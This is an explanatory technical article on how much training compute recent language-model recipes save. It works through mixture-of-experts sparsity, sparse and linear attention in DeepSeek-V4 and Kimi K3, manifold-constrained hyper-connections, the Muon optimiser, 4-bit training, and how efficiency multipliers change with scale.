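The gain may also differ for frontier models, because the evidence comes from much smaller runs. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) used runs of 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP to derive scaling laws for models trained with about 10^24 FLOP, more than 3,000 times the compute of its largest run. It fixed the sparsity at 8 active experts out of 288, based on existing large models, because the best value for its own small runs would have been misleading.

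Other parts of the design have to change along with sparsity. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) finds that the best ratio of expert operations to attention operations rises with total compute, and rises more slowly in sparser models. According to its fitted exponents, ten times more compute raises this ratio about 1.5-fold when a quarter of the experts are active, but only 1.3-fold when one in 32 is active.

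The best training settings also change with sparsity. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) found that raising the active share from 1/32 to 1/16 lowered both the best learning rate and the best batch size, while splitting the experts into smaller ones at the same active share made no material difference. This test used a model with only 10 million active parameters, but it still gives a good reason to distrust comparisons of sparsity levels that use one learning rate for all models. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimiser separately for the same reason.

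### Memory, communication and unstable routing

A mixture of experts saves operations but has to keep all of its parameters in memory. At one byte each, DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 671 GB, which exceeds the combined 640 GB of eight 80 GB chips. Its active parameters alone would fit on one chip. Training needs several times as much memory, because the optimiser stores extra values for every parameter.

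Developers therefore spread the experts over many chips. In every layer with experts, the system sends each token's vector to the chips that hold its experts and brings the results back. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on DeepSeek's next generation of models, calculates when this traffic becomes the bottleneck. Let h be the width of the model and d the width of one expert. Sending one token to one expert takes 6hd FLOP of computation and moves 3h bytes, so the chip does 2d FLOP per byte. In the larger V4 model, d is 3,072, which gives 6,144 FLOP per byte. A chip that sustains 10^15 FLOP per second therefore needs a connection of about 163 GB per second for the traffic to keep up with the computation.

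With experts half as wide, the same chip would need 326 GB per second. Finer experts improve the loss at a given number of FLOP but put more load on the network, so the design with the best compute multiplier can need more chip-hours than another design. DeepSeek divides the experts into waves and sends the data for the next wave while the chips compute the current one, which hides most of the transfer time. In general use of a finished model, this systems improvement made processing 1.50 to 1.73 times faster than strong software without it.

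Routing can also make training unstable. DeepSeek-V3 trained without any rollbacks, but V4's loss spiked repeatedly. DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. One fix was to choose the experts with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters, which breaks the feedback between the router and the rest of the network. This adds about 20% to training time while it is active, so the system turns it on only after a spike. The other fix was to cap certain values inside the experts. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why either fix works.

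Reinforcement learning creates a further problem because one piece of software generates the answers and another trains on them. Small numerical differences between the two can send the same token to different experts, so the training updates parameters that did not produce the answer. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek recorded the experts used during generation and made the training software use the same ones, which it found crucial for stability.

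### Comparing at equal memory

*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) compared mixtures of experts with dense models that had the same total number of parameters, and so needed about as much memory to store. With training compute and data also equal, the mixture of experts performed better, provided that the share of its parameters used for each token lay within a certain range.

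This is consistent with the assumption that a dense model of the same total size is better when both models train on the same number of tokens. A dense model with 10 billion parameters needs 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 200 billion tokens. With the same compute, a mixture of experts with 10 billion total and 2 billion active parameters can train on 1 trillion tokens, five times as many, though it learns less from each one.

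If only 200 billion different tokens are available, the sparse model has to train on them five times. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage requires extra tokens and report that reusing data can supply them. A developer who is short of data rather than compute can expect a gain of less than 7x from sparsity.

In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) also found that a mixture of experts can be the better choice even when memory is the limit, contrary to the conventional view that limited memory favours dense models. They fitted a single scaling law to more than 280 dense and sparse runs. The models had up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters, so even the largest had less than a hundredth of DeepSeek-V3's total.

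### Why attention cost grows with context

In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier token and then adds up information from them, weighted by how well they match. If the vectors have width w, each earlier token takes about 2w FLOP for the comparison and 2w for the addition. A token in a text of n tokens has n/2 earlier tokens on average, so attention takes about 2nw FLOP per token in every layer. The computation that attention needs per token therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the total for the whole text grows with the square of the length.

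The table applies this to a standard transformer with 61 layers and a width of 7,168, the dimensions of the larger V4 model. It has 37.6 billion parameters by the usual formula of 12 × layers × width², so the rest of the forward pass takes 7.5 × 10^10 FLOP per token at any context length.

| Context (tokens) | Attention (FLOP per token) | Attention's share of all FLOP | Largest possible saving from cheaper attention |
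|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3.6 × 10^9 | 5% | 1.05x |
| 65,536 | 5.7 × 10^10 | 43% | 1.8x |
| 131,072 | 1.1 × 10^11 | 60% | 2.5x |
| 1,048,576 | 9.2 × 10^11 | 92% | 13x |

The last column shows how many times fewer operations the model would need if attention over earlier tokens took no computation. Training triples the operations for both attention and the rest of the model, so their shares stay the same.

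### Sparse attention

Most of the earlier tokens in a long text matter little for predicting the next one. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V3.2, uses a small extra component called an indexer to find the ones that do. For the current token t and each earlier token s, it calculates

I(t,s) = Σ_j w_j × ReLU(q_j · k_s)

Here q_j is a short vector that represents what kind of token is relevant to token t, k_s is a short vector for token s, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The sum runs over a few parallel "heads" with weights w_j. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. For the last token of a 131,072-token text, that is 64 times fewer tokens than full attention uses.

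The indexer still has to score every earlier token, so its computation also grows with the square of the context length. It has few heads and uses 8-bit numbers, so each comparison takes little computation. But every layer has its own indexer, and *IndexCache* (2026) points out that together they account for a significant part of the attention computation at long context. It proposes sharing the selected tokens between layers.

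DeepSeek added sparse attention to a model it had already trained. It first froze that model and trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to imitate the weights full attention gives to each token. It then trained the whole model with sparse attention on another 944 billion tokens. DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality on short or long texts compared with the previous version.

V4 compresses the stored information about the text before applying attention. Some layers merge the information for every 4 tokens into one entry, and an indexer selects which entries to use (1,024 in the larger model). Other layers merge every 128 tokens and use all the resulting entries. For a text of 1,048,576 tokens, the indexer scores 262,144 entries, while the heavily compressed layers process only 8,192. Each layer also uses the most recent 128 tokens in full, because nearby words usually matter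 most.

With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model uses 27% as many operations as V3.2 to produce one token, although it has more active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* converts all operations to 8-bit equivalents for this comparison, so part of the reduction comes from lower-precision arithmetic in the indexer.

### Hybrid linear attention

Linear attention replaces the search through earlier tokens with a summary of fixed size. The model reads and updates this summary at each new token, so the computation per token stays the same however long the text is. In Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, the summary is a 128-by-128 matrix for each attention head, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

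A summary of fixed size can't preserve every detail of a long text, so developers mix the two kinds of attention. arxiviq's *Kimi K3* describes a ratio of three linear-attention layers to one full-attention layer. If the transformer in the table used this mix, and the linear-attention layers needed almost no computation beyond that for their parameters, it would need about 3.3 times fewer operations per token at a million tokens, but only about 3% fewer at 4,096 tokens.

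Measured speeds follow this pattern. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* reports that an earlier, smaller model with such a mix runs at about the same speed as full attention at 4,000 tokens, 3.98 times the speed at 128,000 and 6.3 times at a million. The last figure is for generating tokens one at a time. It exceeds the saving in operations, probably because generation also spends much of its time reading stored data from memory, and the linear layers have much less to read.

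### Savings in training and savings in use

A model that generates text stores the vectors of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. DeepSeek-V3 shrinks this cache by storing one short compressed vector for each token and layer, from which attention can recover the longer ones. At a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4's cache is 10% of the size of V3.2's. A smaller cache lets a chip serve more users or longer texts at once. It doesn't reduce pretraining compute, because the model processes all the tokens of a text together during pretraining and doesn't need the cache.

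More efficient attention saves training compute only to the extent that training uses long texts. On texts of 4,096 tokens, even attention that required no compute would give a multiplier of at most 1.05x. V3.2's sparse attention raised total pretraining compute because the extra 944 billion tokens, at 2.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, took about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6% of DeepSeek-V3's original pretraining. Sparse attention probably recovered some of this compute in post-training, where the model generates long answers. DeepSeek used more than 10% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining.

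V4's smaller model, by contrast, used full attention for the first trillion of its 32 trillion training tokens and then switched to sparse attention at a text length of 64,000 tokens. Most of its training therefore seems to have used long texts, for which full attention would have required much more computation. V4's design saves training computation compared with a recipe that uses full attention on texts of the same length. If the comparison is instead with a recipe that trains mostly on short texts, the main benefit of V4's design is a longer context, which would barely show up in a comparison of loss on short texts.

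### Hyper-connections

Other changes aim to get a lower loss out of nearly the same number of operations. One of them concerns the way layers pass information on. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector, and this sum, known as the residual stream, carries the token through the network. Hyper-connections replace the single stream with several parallel ones. With the streams stacked as the rows of a matrix X, each layer F performs the update

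X_next = B × X + C × F(A × X)

A combines the streams into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output over the streams, and B mixes the streams with one another. The layer's input stays the same width, so the layer itself needs no more computation than before.

B causes trouble in deep networks because its effect compounds. If every layer enlarged the streams by 10%, 61 layers would enlarge them 335-fold. *mHC* reports in its abstract that hyper-connections substantially improve performance but make training severely unstable.

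Manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC, solve this by restricting B. All its entries must be non-negative, and every row and every column must add up to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so the mixing can't enlarge them. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so the guarantee holds through any number of layers. To produce such a matrix, the model makes all entries positive and then repeatedly divides the columns and rows by their sums, for 20 rounds in V4. This only approximates the constraint, and *mHC-lite* (2026) proposes a version that doesn't need the 20 rounds.

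V4 uses four streams. The parameters that generate A, B and C make up roughly 0.2% of the larger model's active parameters, so they would add almost nothing to a FLOP count. But moving the extra streams around lengthens the main stage of training by 6.7%, even after DeepSeek optimised the software. A gain of 1.10x in FLOP would therefore shrink to about 1.03x in chip time.

*mHC* (Xie, 2025) tested the method on models with 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The larger V4 model has about 60 times as many parameters as the largest of these, and its successful training is good evidence that the method remains stable at that scale. It is weaker evidence of the size of the gain, because V4 introduced mHC together with a new attention design and the Muon optimiser.

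### What DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 combine

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Training FLOP per token (6N) | Attention | Links between layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 2.2 × 10^11 | Full, with compressed cache | Standard |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 0.8 × 10^11 | Compressed and sparse | mHC |
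| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 2.9 × 10^11 | Compressed and sparse | mHC |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 6.2 × 10^11 | Three linear layers to one full | Attention Residuals |

The newer models are all sparser than DeepSeek-V3, in line with the scaling laws. V4-Pro uses 6 of 384 experts for each token, plus one shared expert, and *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that its model uses 16 of 896. The active share of parameters is higher than the active share of experts because every token also passes through attention and the other shared components.

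Kimi K3's Attention Residuals address the same weakness in the standard design as mHC. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that they let each layer draw selectively on earlier layers, whereas the standard design adds all earlier outputs together equally. Moonshot AI claims that all of K3's changes together, including better training data, give a gain of about 2.5x over its previous model, K2.

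V4-Flash gives a rough idea of what such a combination achieves. In DeepSeek's own tests of the base models, it beats V3.2 on most benchmarks with 2.8 times fewer active parameters, though it is clearly worse on some coding and mathematics tests (56.8 against 63.9 on BigCodeBench). But it trained on about twice as many tokens, so by the 6ND rule it took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with about 3.5 × 10^24 for V3.2 including the original V3 run, a saving of only 1.4x. The rule also leaves out attention, which probably took a larger share of the compute in V4-Flash because its training texts were longer. DeepSeek credits better data and training methods as well as the architecture, so the architecture alone saved less than 1.4x, unless V3.2 would have needed much more compute to match V4-Flash's higher scores.

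## Optimisers, number formats and training schedules

Architecture sets the number of operations per token. The rest of the training recipe affects how much the model learns per operation, how fast the chips perform the operations and how often a run fails. Only an increase in learning per operation raises the compute multiplier.

### How an optimiser works

After each batch of text, the backward pass computes a gradient for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. An optimiser turns these gradients into updates. The simplest one subtracts the gradient times a learning rate η from each parameter. But gradients differ widely in size between parameters, so a learning rate that suits one parameter is far too large or small for another.

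AdamW corrects for this separately for each parameter w. It keeps two running averages, m of the gradient g and v of its square:

m ← β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × g

v ← β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g²

w ← w − η × (m / (√v + ε) + λ × w)

The constants β₁ and β₂ are close to 1, ε prevents division by zero, and λ is the weight decay. If one parameter has a steady gradient of 0.1 and another has one of 0.001, m/√v is about 1 for both, so both move by about η per step. If a gradient alternates between +0.1 and −0.1, m stays near 0, so the parameter hardly moves.

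Most of a transformer's parameters belong to matrices, and AdamW ignores this structure. Muon keeps only the average gradient, arranged as a matrix M, and orthogonalises it. A matrix stretches some directions more than others. Orthogonalising keeps the directions but makes all the stretches equal to 1. Take this 2-by-2 example:

M = [1.0, 0.9; 0.9, 1.0]

Suppose the gradient is the matrix [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1], which stretches the direction (1, 1) by 1.9 and the direction (1, −1) by 0.1. With steady gradients, AdamW would turn all four entries into about 1, and that update changes only the direction (1, 1). Muon's ideal update is [1, 0; 0, 1], which changes both directions equally, so the model also learns from weaker patterns in the gradients.

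Exact orthogonalisation is slow, so Muon approximates it. It divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, calls the result X, and repeats this step, usually five times:

X ← 3.4445 × X − 4.7750 × (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 × (XXᵀ)²X

In the example, the stretches start at 0.999 and 0.053 and end at 0.70 and 0.79. The final values are only roughly equal, but Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that using ten rounds made the result more accurate but did not improve the model.

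### How much Muon saves

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Moonshot AI, found that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank in larger models and longer runs. They added weight decay, because some parameters had grown too large, and rescaled the updates to a consistent size across matrices. A typical entry of Muon's update is 1 divided by the square root of the matrix's larger dimension, or 0.011 for a matrix of 2,048 by 8,192, while AdamW's is usually 0.2 to 0.4. Multiplying Muon's update by 0.2 times that square root brings a typical entry to 0.2 for every matrix, so Muon can use the same learning rate as AdamW.

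With these changes, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's FLOP for the same loss, a multiplier of 1.9x. The test used dense models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the team tuned AdamW with a grid search. The fitted curves were

AdamW: L = 2.608 × C^(−0.054)

Muon: L = 2.506 × C^(−0.052)

AdamW's curve falls slightly faster, so on these fits the multiplier shrinks by about 8% with every tenfold increase in compute. If the multiplier was 1.9x at the largest test run (3.5 × 10^20 FLOP), it would be about 1.4x at the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train Kimi K2, Moonshot AI's later and much larger model. The published exponents are rounded, so they are consistent with anything from 1.1x to 1.6x at that scale.

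Moonshot AI also used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.2 billion active parameters, and trained a version with AdamW for comparison. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon version scored 37.2 on the programming test HumanEval and the AdamW version scored 29.3, but their scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU were nearly equal, at 60.4 and 60.2. Neither model had finished its learning-rate decay, which makes the comparison less reliable.

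Other groups measured smaller savings. Wen and colleagues, using carefully tuned baselines, found a gain of 1.4x that fell to 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found a steady gain of about 1.4x between 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled the learning rate incorrectly, the gain quickly vanished as models grew. They suspect that poorly chosen settings for the larger models explain much of the disagreement.

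The largest direct comparison comes from NVIDIA. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion total and 8 billion active parameters, using about 5 × 10^22 FLOP per run. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW, but they do not report a compute multiplier. On the largest model, Muon averaged 63.5 on coding, against 59.0 for AdamW, and 80.8 on mathematics, against 84.0. The Muon run also used batches twice as large and increased the batch size gradually at the start, so these differences may not be due to the optimiser alone.

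Muon also remained stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse. Larger batches let more chips work in parallel, which shortens a run without reducing its FLOP. In the same study, a modified version of SOAP, which Wen and colleagues also tested, did slightly better than Muon but needed much more memory.

A lower pretraining loss may not lead to a better finished model. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon. In larger models, this reversal came at fewer tokens per parameter. In an earlier test by Moonshot AI, however, a model trained with Muon in both stages scored 68.0 on the mathematics test GSM8K, against 64.6 with AdamW in both. But a model pretrained with Muon and fine-tuned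 with AdamW scored 50.2 on MMLU, below the 52.0 for AdamW in both stages. The saving in pretraining could therefore overstate Muon's benefit to the finished model.

### Making Muon work in large models

When Moonshot AI tried Muon on a model with 53 billion total parameters, some attention scores, which measure how well two tokens match, grew past 1,000. Scores this large can make training diverge. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the remedy, QK-Clip, which checks the highest score S in each attention head after each update. If S exceeds 100, QK-Clip multiplies the parameters that produce each side of the match by √(100/S). If S is 400, for example, it halves both sides, which brings the score back to 100.

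With its attention scores clipped at a set limit, Kimi K2, which has 1.04 trillion total parameters, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The highest scores stayed at the limit early on and fell below it after about 30% of the training steps, so clipping mattered mainly at the start. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek's model instead normalises queries and keys before comparing them, so it doesn't need clipping.

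Developers have kept refining Muon. Attention heads usually share one large query matrix, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports better results from orthogonalising each head's part separately. It adds that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 found the same advantage.

Muon stores one running average per parameter where AdamW stores two, which saves memory. However, Muon's update requires the whole of each matrix, while AdamW can split the parameters among chips in any way. *Dion* (2025) cites an estimate that Muon's arithmetic would add only 0.5% to a run the size of Llama 3 405B. But it warns that Moonshot AI's software repeated the same calculation on many chips, which would make the optimiser a bottleneck at that size. Khona and colleagues avoid most of this repetition by assigning whole layers to individual chips.

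### What 8-bit and 4-bit formats store

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size and a mantissa that holds its leading digits. Formats with fewer bits need simpler circuits and less memory traffic, so a chip can do more operations per second. The speeds below are peak figures for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, from the company's 2025 report on 4-bit training, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*.

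| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Peak speed relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits) | 8 | 7 | 1x |
| FP8 (8 bits, more precise variant) | 4 | 3 | 2x |
| FP4 (4 bits) | 2 | 1 | 4x to 6x |

An FP4 number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. To cover the values in a real model, NVIDIA's NVFP4 format gives every block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which brings storage to 4.5 bits per number. If the largest number in a block is 0.12, the scale factor is 0.12/6 = 0.02. A value of 0.047 then becomes 2.35, rounds to 2 and is decoded as 0.040, an error of 15%. A value of 0.004 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero.

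### Why errors accumulate

Random errors partly cancel over many steps, but errors in the same direction add up. If the software always rounds 0.2 down to 0, a gradient of 0.2 has no effect even if it recurs ten thousand times. Stochastic rounding fixes this by rounding 0.2 up to 0.5 40% of the time and down to 0 otherwise. The average is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, but the rounding adds more noise.

Rounding can also make sums wrong. In the 16-bit format FP16, adding 1 to a total 10,000 times, starting from zero, gives 2,048, because the format can't represent 2,049 and rounds it down to 2,048. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* repeats an unconfirmed account that an error of this kind in the software that adds up gradients across chips slowed GPT-4's original training.

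NVIDIA therefore uses 4-bit numbers only as inputs to the matrix multiplications in most layers. The embeddings (which turn tokens into vectors), the output layer, the normalisation steps and the core of attention stay in 16 or 32 bits. About 15% of the layers that could use 4 bits also stay in 16 or 32 bits, mostly near the end of the network. The optimiser keeps its running averages and a master copy of the parameters in 32 bits because individual updates are tiny. In the 16-bit format BF16, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, so an update of 0.001 to a parameter of 1 would be lost to rounding.

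Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, tested training without the 16-bit layers. Training of an 8-billion-parameter model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens, although earlier work had trained small models without such layers. They also found that correcting bias mattered most for the gradients, and that early in training, weaker recipes often looked better than the best ones.

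### What low precision saves

A multiplication counts as one FLOP whether its inputs have 4 bits or 16, so lowering the precision doesn't change the 6ND total. Low precision saves chip-hours and money, as faster chips do, but a low-precision recipe that reached exactly the same loss would have a multiplier of 1.

Early evidence suggested that 4 bits would be too few for training. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, modelled lower precision as a reduction in the effective number of parameters and estimated that the best precision for training was about 7 to 8 bits. Later work on 4-bit training, which Agrusa and colleagues summarise, separates two effects: rounding in the forward pass acts like having fewer parameters, and bias in the backward pass acts like having less data.

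NVIDIA's 2025 report, the main test of 4-bit training on a long run, compares 4-bit and 8-bit training of a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The 4-bit loss was less than 1% above the 8-bit loss for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% above it by the end. The 4-bit model scored 62.58 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against 62.62 for the 8-bit model, but averaged 56.7 on coding against 59.5.

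A loss gap of 1.5% may correspond to a large difference in compute. The run took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, close to Chinchilla's budget, and at that scale a loss difference of 0.03 nats corresponds to roughly a factor of 2 in compute on Hoffmann and colleagues' fit. The 4-bit recipe would then have a multiplier of about 0.5, so arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit would save nothing at equal loss. This estimate is crude because the fit comes from different data and from models with far fewer tokens per parameter, and most benchmark scores barely changed. Still, any estimate of the gain from 4-bit training should include the loss gap as well as the speed. Agrusa and colleagues' improved recipe ended 0.81% above BF16 on a mixture of experts with 30 billion total parameters and just under 1.2% above it on the 8-billion model, both after 1 trillion tokens.

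The speed-up of a whole run is also much smaller than the peak figures. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that 4-bit training of a 4-billion-parameter model was about 20% faster than BF16 training. If the multiplications ran four times as fast in 4-bit, a 1.2x overall gain would mean that they had taken up only 22% of the original training time. If they had taken up 80%, the overall gain would have been 2.5x.

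NVIDIA found that returning to 16 bits for the learning-rate decay reduces the loss gap. Dory1.0-4B's training was planned for 6 trillion tokens and switched to 16 bits after 4.5 trillion, around the start of the decay. Processing 76% of the tokens 1.2 times as fast makes the whole run about 1.14 times as fast.

NVIDIA has since used four-bit training for much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) has 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active, and was trained on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active.

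### Multi-token prediction

In ordinary training, the model predicts only the next token at each position. Multi-token prediction adds a small module that also predicts the token after that. Adding the module's error to the training loss gives the main model an extra signal from the same text. In DeepSeek's tests for V3, this improved most benchmark scores. The module needs computation, so a fair estimate of the compute multiplier has to count its FLOP.

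The module can also speed up the finished model through speculative decoding:

1. The main model produces a token, and the module drafts the one after it.
2. The main model processes both in a single pass and checks whether it agrees with the draft.
3. If it agrees, the pass yields two tokens. Otherwise the system discards the draft and keeps the main model's own token.

Checking two tokens takes hardly longer than producing one, because most of the time goes to reading the parameters from memory. If the main model accepts 85% of the drafted tokens, each pass yields 1.85 tokens on average. DeepSeek reported that V3 accepted 85% to 90% of them and generated about 1.8 times as many tokens per second.

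NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with two such modules, which share parameters. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adapts the module to draft several tokens in a row, each from the one before. This speeds up text generation, including during reinforcement learning, but doesn't reduce pretraining FLOP.

### Learning-rate schedules

Developers usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training, because early gradients are erratic. A cosine schedule then lowers it throughout the rest of the run, so developers must choose the run's length in advance. A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in the last part. NVIDIA kept the rate constant for the first 80% of training its 12-billion-parameter model.

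The main saving is in experiments. To get finished models at 100, 200, 300 and 400 billion tokens, researchers using cosine schedules need four separate runs, or 1,000 billion tokens. With a constant learning rate and a decay over the last 20%, they can train one model for 320 billion tokens and branch off a decay for each length. The decays take 20, 40, 60 and 80 billion tokens, for a total of 520 billion. The final training run needs the same compute with either schedule.

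The decay can follow different shapes. Khona and colleagues, like the developers of Dory1.0-4B, multiplied the peak rate by roughly 1 − √t, where t is the completed fraction of the decay. The rate therefore halves in the first quarter of the decay and falls more slowly afterwards.

### Carrying settings from small to large models

The best learning rate changes with model size, so developers tune a small model and use a scaling rule to convert its settings for a larger one. The best-known rule, maximal update parameterisation (μP), keeps the effect of an update on each layer's output the same at every width.

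AdamW changes every parameter by about the learning rate, η, in each update. Each output of a layer is a sum over d inputs, where d is the layer's width. Because the update was computed from similar inputs, the changes to the terms of this sum mostly add up instead of cancelling, so the output changes by about η × d. To keep this change constant as the width grows, η must be proportional to 1/d. A learning rate of 0.0032 that works at a width of 256 therefore becomes 0.0001 at a width of 8,192.

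For Muon, Qiu and colleagues derive a learning rate proportional to the square root of the ratio of a matrix's outputs to its inputs, so a square matrix keeps the same rate at any width. They consider Moonshot AI's method of matching AdamW's update size incorrect because it gives larger matrices larger total updates. Khona and colleagues still found gains for Muon using that method, so it evidently works, though perhaps not as well as it could. Qiu and colleagues also found that the best learning rate still drifted somewhat under μP for certain optimisers, and that weight decay should be proportional to 1/width.

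The learning rate needs a separate adjustment for batch size. Larger batches average out more noise, so Khona and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, doubling it when the number of tokens per batch quadrupled.

Tuning on a model with a hundredth of the parameters and a hundredth of the tokens takes one ten-thousandth of the compute per run, so 20 trial runs use 0.2% of the compute of the large run. If a bad setting makes the large run fail irrecoverably after 300 billion of 1,000 billion tokens, 30% of its planned compute is wasted. A multiplier calculated from two successful runs doesn't include the compute saved by avoiding such failures.

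Small trials still miss some failures. Khona and colleagues found that the standard version of SOAP made a 621-million-parameter model temporarily unstable. The same fault made an 8-billion-parameter model diverge. The risk grows when developers combine several changes, because each can introduce a slight bias that is hard to trace.

| Method | What it saves | Reported gain | Scale tested | Reported by | Reproduced by others? |
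|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon instead of AdamW | Training FLOP | 1.9x | 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters | Liu and colleagues | Partly: 1.4x in Qiu and colleagues, 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters in Wen and colleagues |
| QK-Clip | Failed runs | No loss spikes in 15.5 trillion tokens | 1.04 trillion total parameters | *Kimi K2* | DeepSeek solved the same problem with normalisation |
| 4-bit training | Chip time, not FLOP | 1.2x over BF16 | 4 billion parameters | *Dory1.0-4B* | NVIDIA has confirmed stable training in larger models; the 1.2x comes from one run |
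| Multi-token prediction | Time to generate text | About 1.8x | 671 billion total parameters | DeepSeek | NVIDIA uses it for the same purpose |
| Constant learning rate with late decay | Experiments at several budgets | 1.9x in the example above | 12 billion parameters, for the schedule itself | Calculated here | The schedule is in use at several developers; the saving depends on the experiments |
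| Scaling rules for settings | Tuning and failed runs | Kept Muon's gain at about 1.4x | 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | Khona and colleagues found gains at larger scale with a different rule |

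## Testing whether a gain holds at larger scale

Developers usually test a new recipe in small runs, often below 10^21 FLOP, and then decide whether to use it at 10^24 FLOP or more. A 1.4x multiplier in the small runs may stay the same, disappear or grow at the larger scale, depending mainly on the exponents of the old and new recipes' scaling laws.

### The multiplier as a function of compute

Suppose the reducible loss is a × C^(−p) for the old recipe and b × C^(−q) for the new one. Both have the same irreducible loss E, because E is a property of the text. If the old recipe uses compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with some other amount C′:

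b × C′^(−q) = a × C^(−p)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the multiplier:

f(C) = C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If p = q, the multiplier is (a/b)^(1/q) at every scale. The multiplier grows with compute if q > p and shrinks if q < p.

If p = 0.08 and q = 0.10, the power of C is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so each tenfold rise in compute raises the multiplier by 10^0.2 = 1.58x. Going from 10^19 to 10^25 FLOP raises it by 10^1.2, or about 16x. A new recipe that needs twice as much compute as the old recipe at 10^19 FLOP would break even before 10^21 FLOP and have a multiplier of about 8x at 10^25 FLOP.

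Here C is the old recipe's compute. Some researchers plot the multiplier against the new recipe's compute instead, which changes the power of C to q/p − 1 = 0.25. With the same two curves, the multiplier then grows 1.78x for each tenfold rise in compute and 32x over six orders of magnitude, so researchers who report such growth need to state which recipe's compute they used.

### From LSTMs to transformers

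In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the efficiency gained in language models between 2012 and 2023 depended on scale. They first tested components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer one at a time, swapping a modern component for an older one and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern component | Older component | Gain |
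|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87x |
| AdamW | Gradient descent with momentum (SGD) | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU, a non-linear function in the feed-forward network | GeLU | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to normalise | LayerNorm | 1.09x |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05x |

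The gains from individual changes did not multiply when combined. A transformer with the older normalisation, position encoding, non-linear function and schedule needed 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one, rather than the 3.55 times predicted by multiplying the individual gains. For all the changes together, including the step from the pre-transformer architecture, the measured gain was 7.9x, while the product of the individual gains was 21.7x. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an old component reduces efficiency more in a modern model than it did alongside other components of its own time.

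Part of the shortfall depends on the method used to measure the gain. The measured figures come from fitted curves. Individual training curves give 2.7x for the transformer changes, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55x, but only 5.9x for all the changes together. With either method, multiplying gains from separate papers will probably overstate the total.

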